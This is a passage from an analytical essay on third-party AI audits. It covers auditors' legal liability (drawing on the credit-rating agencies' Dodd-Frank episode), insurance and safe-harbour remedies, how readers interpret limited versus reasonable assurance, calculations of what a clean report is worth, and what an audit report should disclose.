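From 1982 the same rule also exempted the large credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay. After the financial crisis, Congress repealed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010. A company that put a rating in its registration statement then needed the agency's written consent, and an agency that consented would be liable as an expert.

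The rating agencies refused to let issuers publish their ratings. This hit bonds backed by car loans and similar assets hardest, because Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules required their prospectuses to disclose a rating whenever the sale depended on one. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes how a $1.08 billion sale by Ford's finance arm stalled after four agencies withdrew permission. According to *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), a letter of protest to the SEC from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, all public offerings of such bonds stopped on 22 July.

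The same day, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against issuers that left out the ratings, and Ford's sale went ahead. Cross (2010), in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*, called this a six-month transition and expected little effect on ordinary corporate bonds, which had different disclosure rules. The agencies were still refusing in November, and the SEC's *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010) extended the relief "pending further notice". Issuers were still using it in January 2013, according to the law firm Chapman's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013).

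The agencies went on selling ratings in the meantime and declined only the use that carried expert liability. According to SEC staff answers reproduced by PwC, issuers needed no consent to put ratings in term sheets or press releases.

Both sides could cite this episode. Lawyers for Moody's had warned in 2009 that agencies might be unable to issue ratings under "crushing liability", and the refusals seem to confirm that the agencies were at least willing to withdraw. An industry body, the American Securitization Forum, claimed that without the extension the whole public market would have closed in January 2011 (Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*). The Massachusetts letter argued that the SEC could have let the market price the new liability, or admitted new agencies willing to accept it. It also quoted a standard legal text on earlier fears about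 section 11, under which there was no substantial recovery for 30 years.

The critics have a strong point, because the SEC gave in so quickly that nobody learned what price the agencies would have accepted. But the agencies had a powerful bargaining position, since there were few of them and the rules made their product compulsory. Illinois could create the same conditions in 2028 if only a few firms are competent to audit frontier developers and all of them refuse to sign at the level the state expects.

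AI assessors could face the same choice as the agencies even without a new law. If a developer sells shares to the public and quotes an assessor's conclusion as expert opinion in its registration statement, Rule 436 would require the assessor's written consent. The exemption for reviews covers only interim financial information, so a limited-assurance report on safety would not qualify. If the assessor refused consent, the developer could still praise the assessor's report in a press release.

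### What an AI assessor has to lose

Two of the California court's three reasons for protecting auditors are stronger for AI, because the harm could be far out of proportion to the auditor's fault and the industry is young. The third reason, that third parties can protect themselves through private arrangements, fails for the most important victims. A venture capitalist can commission a second audit, but someone harmed by a pathogen that a model helped make had no dealings with the developer or the auditor.

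Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less capital than developers or insurers, and may rationally decline to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent assessment is most valuable. They also mention that a developer could sue an auditor over an honest but unfavourable report that hurt its share price.

A small firm's lack of capital also weakens its reason to be careful. Suppose an assessor with $10 million in capital examines a model that could cause $10 billion of harm. Another month of testing would cost $200,000 and lower the chance of missing a catastrophic flaw by 0.1 percentage points. That month is worth $10 million to society. But the assessor cannot lose more than its capital, so if it worried only about lawsuits, the month would be worth only $10,000 to it, and it would stop testing.

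A large accounting firm with $5 billion to lose would do the extra month of work, because the same calculation gives $5 million. But it would also charge far more to sign. If each engagement carries a 1% chance of a ruinous judgment, the large firm has to add $50 million to a fee of perhaps $1 million, while the small firm has to add only $100,000. Unlimited liability would therefore leave high-assurance opinions to small firms that can't pay the judgments.

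An assessor may also have closed by the time anybody sues. The SEC faced this problem after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. According to FindLaw's *Written consents*, companies that cannot obtain Andersen's consent after reasonable efforts may file without it if they clearly disclose how this limits what investors can recover. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Written consents* shows that the rule was still in force in June 2026. AI audit reports could carry a similar notice stating how much capital and insurance the assessor has to cover claims.

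Insurance does not currently fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others are starting to offer specialised cover. They expect insurance to work best for the operational risks of deploying AI, and less well for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An assessor may therefore be able to insure against missing a fault in a customer-service agent but not against missing a biological threat.

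### How a firm would protect itself

A firm that wants the work but fears the liability has several options. The table shows how each would change the report on the developer's forty releases.

| Response | What the firm does | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | Signs as asked, for a much higher fee | They get the full opinion, if the developer will pay for it |
| Narrow the scope | Covers the order of tests and signatures, and leaves out whether the tests were any good | They get a firm answer to a smaller question |
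| Restrict the use | Addresses the report to the board and one insurer, and forbids others to rely on it | The public cannot sue, and may see only the developer's summary |
| Lower the level | Gives limited assurance | They get a weaker conclusion on the same claim |
| Refuse | Leaves the engagement to another firm | They get no report, or one from a firm with less to lose |

Restricting who may use the report fits the Restatement rule closely, because an auditor who agreed that only named readers would see it faces little risk of liability for anyone else's financial losses. The restriction might give less protection against claims for physical injury.

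Narrowing the scope is probably auditors' most likely response to liability, and the auditors of Europe's online platforms have already done it. A reader who looked only at the title or the level of assurance would miss the change.

### Whether liability improves the work

The best evidence here comes from credit rating agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the act, between 2006 and 2012. The agencies had avoided expert liability for their ratings, but the act still increased their legal exposure, for example by making it easier for the SEC to penalise them. If liability worked as its supporters hoped, ratings should have become more accurate. Or agencies might have given lower ratings, because they now risked heavier penalties for being too optimistic than for being too pessimistic.

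The second effect dominated. The odds that an agency rated a bond below investment grade rose by a factor of 1.19, other things being equal. The odds of a false warning, a low rating on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Investors also took downgrades less seriously. Before the act, a company's bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% after a downgrade. After the act, they fell by 0.65%. In industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced the least competition from Fitch, and so had the most reputation to protect, the odds of a false warning rose by a factor of 8.21.

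The act also hurt borrowers. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that low-rated firms issued less debt and invested less after the act than similar firms without ratings. But ratings may not have had much information to lose, since Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015) found that rating changes gave investors little information even before the crisis.

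The study of ratings does not settle how auditors would respond to liability. An agency can lower a rating by one grade with little consequence for itself, whereas an auditor who qualifies a report without good reason has to defend the decision to a paying client. An auditor can also respond to liability by collecting more evidence. In AI, though, doubt about what a model can do often remains after an auditor has collected all the available evidence, and a nervous auditor would then be tempted to qualify every report.

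Qualified reports would be less useful if fear of lawsuits led auditors to qualify more of their reports on sound developers. Suppose 10% of developers have a material failure, and auditors qualify their reports on 85% of those and on 5% of sound developers. A qualified report then means there is a 65% chance of a real failure. If the 5% rises to 20%, the chance falls to 32%, and customers would have good reason to start ignoring qualifications.

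### Remedies and their critics

The simplest remedy is a cap on liability, though it makes firms more willing to sign without making them more careful. After the Wirecard scandal, Germany raised its cap for auditors of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removed it for gross negligence. With a cap of $16 million, the large accounting firm in the example above would have to add only $160,000 to its fee instead of $50 million, so it might well sign. But an extra month of testing would then be worth only $16,000 to the firm, well below its cost.

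A safe harbour protects an auditor who meets stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for good-faith auditing and safety research. It would protect people from lawsuits and account suspension only if they follow best practice, disclose their findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law. Some uncertainty would remain when the auditor signed, because a court would decide afterwards whether the auditor had met the conditions.

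A safe harbour tied to weak professional standards would protect an auditor who had faithfully carried out a useless test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

Statutory immunity would go further and bar lawsuits altogether. Brundage and colleagues oppose blanket immunity and warn of a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor answers for harm within the scope of the audit. This danger is greatest if the audit also protects the developer from liability. The non-profit Fathom proposes partial protection from some kinds of liability for developers that volunteer for checks by government-licensed verifiers. Brundage and colleagues think the case for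 such protection is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not prevent. They think broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

Scholl goes further and rejects the idea in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He argues that verifiers would compete on speed and cost, as rating agencies did before 2008, when a bank that disliked one agency's view could go to another. Penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. He also cites the accountants of the failed crypto exchange FTX, who were fined $745,000. His argument is persuasive about a market in which developers choose their verifiers, but it counts as much against letting them choose as against limiting liability.

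State backing would help cover losses too large for any private firm. The usual model is American nuclear power, where plant operators must carry private insurance and pay into a common fund after a serious accident. The law limits total liability, and the cover includes suppliers and contractors. A similar scheme for AI could require developers to pay for cover that includes their auditors. Critics call the nuclear limit a hidden subsidy, and an AI scheme would invite the same complaint, since victims or taxpayers would bear any losses beyond the fund.

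Compulsory insurance without state backing would cost the public less, and an insurer that expected to pay claims would have a reason to check the auditor's work. But a legal requirement does not guarantee that insurers will offer the cover. Brundage and colleagues instead ask governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI harm, and to require explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers. These steps would at least show which risks nobody will insure.

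### The case for an opinion that someone can sue over

The opposing case is that an opinion is worth less if its author loses nothing by being wrong. Large investors made this argument about rating agencies before Dodd-Frank. CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, supported expert liability as a deterrent, and the Council of Institutional Investors said it would make agencies more diligent. The Massachusetts letter described section 11 as imposing a "duty of competence". Liability also helps readers who cannot judge the work themselves, because they can infer that the signer was confident enough to accept the risk.

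Reputation can partly substitute for liability. Readers who trust METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack do so because of its record and the evidence it published, not because they could sue it. But an auditor's reputation suffers only when its mistakes come to light, and an auditor could misjudge the risk of a rare catastrophe for years without anyone noticing. Credit rating agencies had valuable reputations before 2008, yet they still gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities.

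The two sides are easier to reconcile if liability depends on what the auditor could have checked, as it partly does under Rule 436. An auditor who gave reasonable assurance on the release procedure would be liable for negligence up to a cap, with no cap for recklessness or fraud. The auditor would not be liable for negligence over an honest prediction about catastrophic risk, or over information that only the developer could supply, provided the report identified that information. The developer would stay fully liable to anyone its models harmed. If the report said that all forty models had followed the procedure, but records the auditor held showed that one had skipped its test, the auditor would pay. If all forty had followed the procedure and one still helped somebody make a weapon, the claim would be against the developer.

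## How much confidence a reader should take from each level

A reader can misjudge an assurance report by misunderstanding what its level means or by wrongly assuming that the auditor reached it. Accountants call the difference between what people expect of an audit and what they get the "expectation gap". *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report by the international accountancy body ACCA, which surveyed 11,000 members of the public, divides this gap into three parts: a knowledge gap, where people misunderstand what auditors do; a performance gap, where auditors do less than their standards require; and an evolution gap, where audits do not yet offer something that they perhaps should.

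### What investors expect from an audit

In the early 1990s, Marc Epstein and Marshall Geiger asked about 240 American shareholders what assurance auditors should give that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement (*Investor Views of Audit Assurance*, 1994). Each owned at least 100 shares of a listed company.

| Assurance that investors wanted | Against error | Against fraud |
|---|---|---|
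| None | 1.67% | 2.51% |
| Reasonable | 51.05% | 26.36% |
| Absolute | 47.28% | 71.13% |

No audit gives absolute assurance, and investors wanted it most against fraud, where auditors are least able to provide it. But the question was about what auditors *should* provide, so some investors may have known they were not getting it. The question also didn't include a price, and most people will ask for the best version of something that appears free. To fix this, Epstein and Geiger proposed offering shareholders at the annual meeting a choice of audit levels with approximate costs. Their proposal was a form of graded assurance three decades before the AALs.

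Education seemed to help a little. Investors who knew more about accounting and finance were less likely to demand absolute assurance. But accountants had long tried to educate the public, and distributed more than 70,000 copies of an explanatory pamphlet in 1950 alone. Rules issued in 1988 also put the words "reasonable assurance" into the standard audit report, a few years before almost half of the sample asked for more than that.

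Investors also expect audits to cover more than they do. In a 1973 Australian study cited in Reiner Quick's review of survey research, shareholders expected some protection against inefficient management. In a more recent survey, 81% of investors and 88% of chief financial officers agreed that the audited firm's internal controls are effective, compared with 60% of auditors, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Revisiting the Audit Expectations Gap* (2022). Some other gaps had closed since a similar survey in 2001. A customer of an AI developer would make the same kind of mistake by taking a clean report on the release procedure to mean that the models are safe.

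### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

The best recent experiment is by Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*. They recruited 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Participants read a fictional electronics company's disclosure about its water use, with an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows the average ratings.

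| Assurance in the report | Auditors | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 7.52 | 7.38 |
| Limited | 5.80 | 6.49 |

The students could tell the levels apart, but they lowered their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did when assurance dropped from reasonable to limited. The two groups were almost equally confident under reasonable assurance. The students were modestly more confident under limited assurance, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the groups held the same view.

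Real readers may do worse than these students, who had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue. A person skimming a company's website faces no such check. However, the auditors' ratings only reflect what professionals believe, and may be too high or too low.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether ordinary readers rank the two levels correctly. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, tested 436 American nonprofessional investors. When the sustainability assurance report stood alone, participants found the company's information *more* credible with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance, and were willing to invest more. When it was combined with the report on the accounts, the level made no difference. In an earlier version of this research, *The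 Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017) found that participants thought the limited report conveyed more assurance.

Everyday English may explain this. "Reasonable" can sound like "good enough", while "nothing has come to our attention" sounds as if nothing is wrong. But *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), an experiment with business students in Egypt, found the expected order on every main measure. Reasonable assurance from a firm outside accounting also impressed the students more than limited assurance from an audit firm, which is encouraging for AI assessors, since few of them are accountants. However, the experiment had a mixed design, in which participants compare at least some of the versions directly, whereas most people see only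 one report.

Whether a report is assured at all may affect readers' confidence more than the level of assurance does. *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance* describes an experiment with 153 non-expert readers of environmental reports. Without assurance, they believed bad news more readily than good news, which is sensible when a company is reporting on itself. With either level of assurance, that difference disappeared. If customers of AI companies react the same way, an AAL-1 report could remove most of their healthy suspicion while giving them little evidence.

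Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with the AALs. Numbers should at least make the order of the levels clearer than "limited" and "reasonable" do, although some people might take level 1 for the top grade. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) already listed mismatched expectations about the assurance that audits provide among the obstacles to AI audits.

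### Whether the auditor reached the stated level

A reader who understands "reasonable assurance" still has to trust that the auditor did the work. For American listed companies, there is some evidence of whether auditors do, because PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of audits each year. Part I.A of their reports lists the audits in which they think the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The table gives the share of such audits at the four largest firms, from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

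| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits without enough evidence | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Smaller firms did worse, with faults in 34% of inspected audits at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton in 2025. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% in 2025. The brokerage inspections also cover both levels of assurance. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Annual Report on Interim Inspections of Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) reports improved results for examinations at the largest firms and roughly unchanged results for reviews.

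These rates don't show how many company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but it explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated. An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates may overstate how often audits in general are deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, adds that inspections are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

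The fall in the deficiency rate to 8% may overstate how much audits have improved. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to three of 64 in a single year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have put the rate at about 17%. It also notes that the PCAOB has offered no explanation, though it published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, points out that the PCAOB's leadership changed and its budget shrank over the same year. Better audits and gentler inspectors would both lower the rate, and outsiders cannot yet tell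 how much each contributed.

Nobody inspects AI assessors, so readers don't know how often AI audits are deficient. A reader who needs a starting guess should probably use the rate for smaller accounting firms rather than Deloitte's, because AI assessors are newer and work without settled standards.

Some assessors disclose when the conditions for their work were inadequate. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio used it to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release. SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment. Under the standard, at least 20 days are often necessary. A reader who knew only that outsiders had tested Astra for biological risks would have assumed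 much more testing.

### Working out what a clean report is worth

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer materially breached its release procedure this year. Imagine 1,000 developers like this one, of which 200 have a breach. An auditor with a detection risk of 5%, the figure used earlier for reasonable assurance, misses 10 of the 200 breaches. If the auditor raises no false alarms, the 800 developers without a breach also get clean reports. Of the 810 clean reports, 10 are therefore wrong, so for a customer who receives a clean report, the chance of a breach falls from 20% to about 1.2%.

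The table repeats the calculation for other audits. It uses 20% as the detection risk for limited assurance.

| Audit | Breaches missed, out of 200 | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance, nothing hidden | 10 | 1.2% |
| Limited assurance, nothing hidden | 40 | 4.8% |
| Reasonable assurance, one breach in ten hidden | 29 | 3.5% |
| Limited assurance, one breach in ten hidden | 56 | 6.5% |
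| Reasonable assurance, one breach in 100 hidden | 12 | 1.5% |
| Reasonable assurance, half of all breaches outside the scope | 105 | 11.6% |

Readers can use their own numbers to estimate the chance of a breach after a clean report. If there are no false alarms, a clean report multiplies the odds of a breach by the detection risk. For example, a 20% chance of a breach is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With a detection risk of 5%, a clean report lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, which is a chance of about 1.2%.

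These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the detection risk of an audit at any AAL, and another customer might reasonably start from 5% or 50%. The comparisons are more useful than the individual figures. When nothing is hidden, moving from limited to reasonable assurance cuts the remaining doubt by about three-quarters. When the developer hides one breach in ten, the same move cuts it by less than half. An audit that also reduces hidden breaches to one in 100, which is roughly the purpose of AAL-3, lowers the remaining doubt from 3.5% to 1.5%.

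An audit's scope can matter more than its assurance level. Reasonable assurance that covers only half of the places where a breach could occur leaves the customer with more than twice as much doubt as limited assurance on the whole company. If the auditor examines only one of the developer's forty releases, and a breach is equally likely to be in any of them, a clean report lowers the chance that the developer has breached its procedure from 20% to 19.6%.

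Inspection results can go into the same calculation. Suppose, as a guess, that an audit without enough evidence misses half of all breaches. If 8% of audits lack enough evidence, a clean reasonable-assurance report leaves a 2.1% chance of a breach. If 39% do, the chance is 5.3%, slightly higher than after a clean report from a properly conducted limited-assurance audit.

The customer also needs to know whether another auditor examined the developer first. Suppose the developer hires two firms for limited assurance and publishes whichever report is clean. If the firms make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one misses a breach is 36%, and the chance that a developer with a clean report is in breach rises from 4.8% to 8.3%.

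### How a conclusion goes out of date

If forty releases followed the procedure in 2026, that will still be true in 2030, although it will be less useful as a guide to what the developer does next. A statement about the present, such as "the filters block at least 99% of these attacks", can become false as soon as the company changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

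If there is a 2% chance each week that the developer changes something that invalidates the conclusion, the chance that the conclusion still holds is 78% after twelve weeks and 35% after a year. Suppose that after any such change, the chance of a serious failure returns to the customer's original 20%. The chance of a serious failure is then 13% for a customer relying on a year-old reasonable-assurance report, compared with 4.8% for one relying on a new limited-assurance report.

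The simplest protection is an expiry date. It needs no monitoring and a customer can understand it at once, but any date will be too late for some changes and too early for others. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that findings carry explicit validity conditions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the claim about filters, this could work in four steps:

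1. The auditor lists what the conclusion depends on, such as the model's digital fingerprint, the version of the filter and the set of tools the model can use.
2. Software compares the live system with the list, or the developer reports any change within a fixed time.
3. After a change, a public page marks the conclusion as lapsed.
4. The auditor tests the changed part again and either restores the conclusion or withdraws it.

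How much confidence the condition gives a reader depends on the second step. If the developer reports its own changes, the reader again has to rely on the company's word. The monitoring at AAL-2 and above reduces that reliance.

Periodic examinations are enough for subjects that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Brundage and colleagues would use automated monitoring only for parts that change quickly, and would add reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

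Strict conditions also have drawbacks. If every minor update cancelled the conclusion, the page would nearly always show "lapsed" and customers would stop looking at it. Worse, a developer might delay an urgent security fix to protect its status. A sensible rule would let the developer make such fixes at once and give the auditor a few days to check them before the conclusion lapses.

### Whether grades give a false sense of safety

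Scholl compares AI verifiers with the credit rating agencies before 2008, and the comparison is also a reason to be wary of grades. Banks sold their mortgage packages as AAA, the highest grade, and the precision of that label helped to hide the poor judgement behind it. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier because they would not bear all the losses from an accident. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods.

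The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have covered too little to change what employers do.

The most direct criticism of limited assurance comes from critics of sustainability reporting. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, has argued that limited assurance is of little value and "may convey a false sense of comfort". Bhaskar and colleagues think their results support this concern. An AAL-1 label on a chatbot's home page could easily give the same false comfort, particularly if the developer left out the word "limited".

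Describing a company only as "audited" would probably mislead people more than stating the assurance level, because readers who know audits from company accounts are likely to assume reasonable assurance. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the MBA students' confidence was 7.38 when they read a reasonable-assurance report. If students had felt the same about an unlabelled limited-assurance report, they would have been 1.58 points more confident than the auditors. With the label, the difference was 0.69, so on that assumption the label removed more than half of the excess.

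This estimate depends on one experiment and on a guess about what people assume. The results from Dilla and colleagues point the other way, because a reader who thinks limited assurance is the stronger kind would be better off without the label. Still, for AI, the reply is more convincing than the objection. Professional readers such as insurers and procurement officers can learn what a grade means, and they would lose that information if reports left the grade out. Abolishing the grades also would not solve Scholl's problem, because a developer can shop for a lenient auditor whether or not the report carries a grade. The objection is stronger against putting a grade in advertising. A rule could forbid developers to publish the level without the claim it applies to and its expiry date.

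### What a report must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers without training also need a shorter page in plain language. The table shows what that page should contain, with examples for a limited-assurance report on the developer's forty releases and its filters.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
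| The claim and the period | "The company says it followed its release procedure for all 40 models it deployed in 2026 and that its filters are working." |
| What the auditor left out | "We did not judge whether the procedure is strict enough, and we did not look at models that only staff use." |
| The level, and what it could miss | "This is limited assurance, the lower of two levels. We would probably not have noticed a forged test log." |
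| The error the auditor would tolerate | "We treated any skipped safety test as serious. We would have accepted two late signatures." |
| Time and access | "We asked for 20 working days and got 12, so we read fewer test reports than we had planned." |
| What rests on the company's word | "The company gave us the list of models. We did not check it against server records." |
| Who paid, and who could change the text | "The company paid us. It removed two passages for security reasons, and neither affects our conclusion." |
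| Other auditors | "The company told us that no other firm has started this audit in the past two years." |
| When the conclusion lapses | "Our conclusion about the filters ends on 30 June, or earlier if the company replaces them. Our website shows whether it still holds." |

The row about payment should also cover less obvious ties. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to companies' unreleased models and free use of their products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. When Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, neither firm's press release addressed the fact that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

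Someone other than the auditors should probably design the page. Epstein and Geiger wanted the SEC to write a similar plain-English guide to company audits, because readers might suspect auditors of excusing themselves if they wrote it. They also recommended testing the wording of audit reports on investors, bankers and court officials. For AI audits, testers could show customers the page, ask them what the auditor would have missed, and rewrite any row that most of them get wrong.
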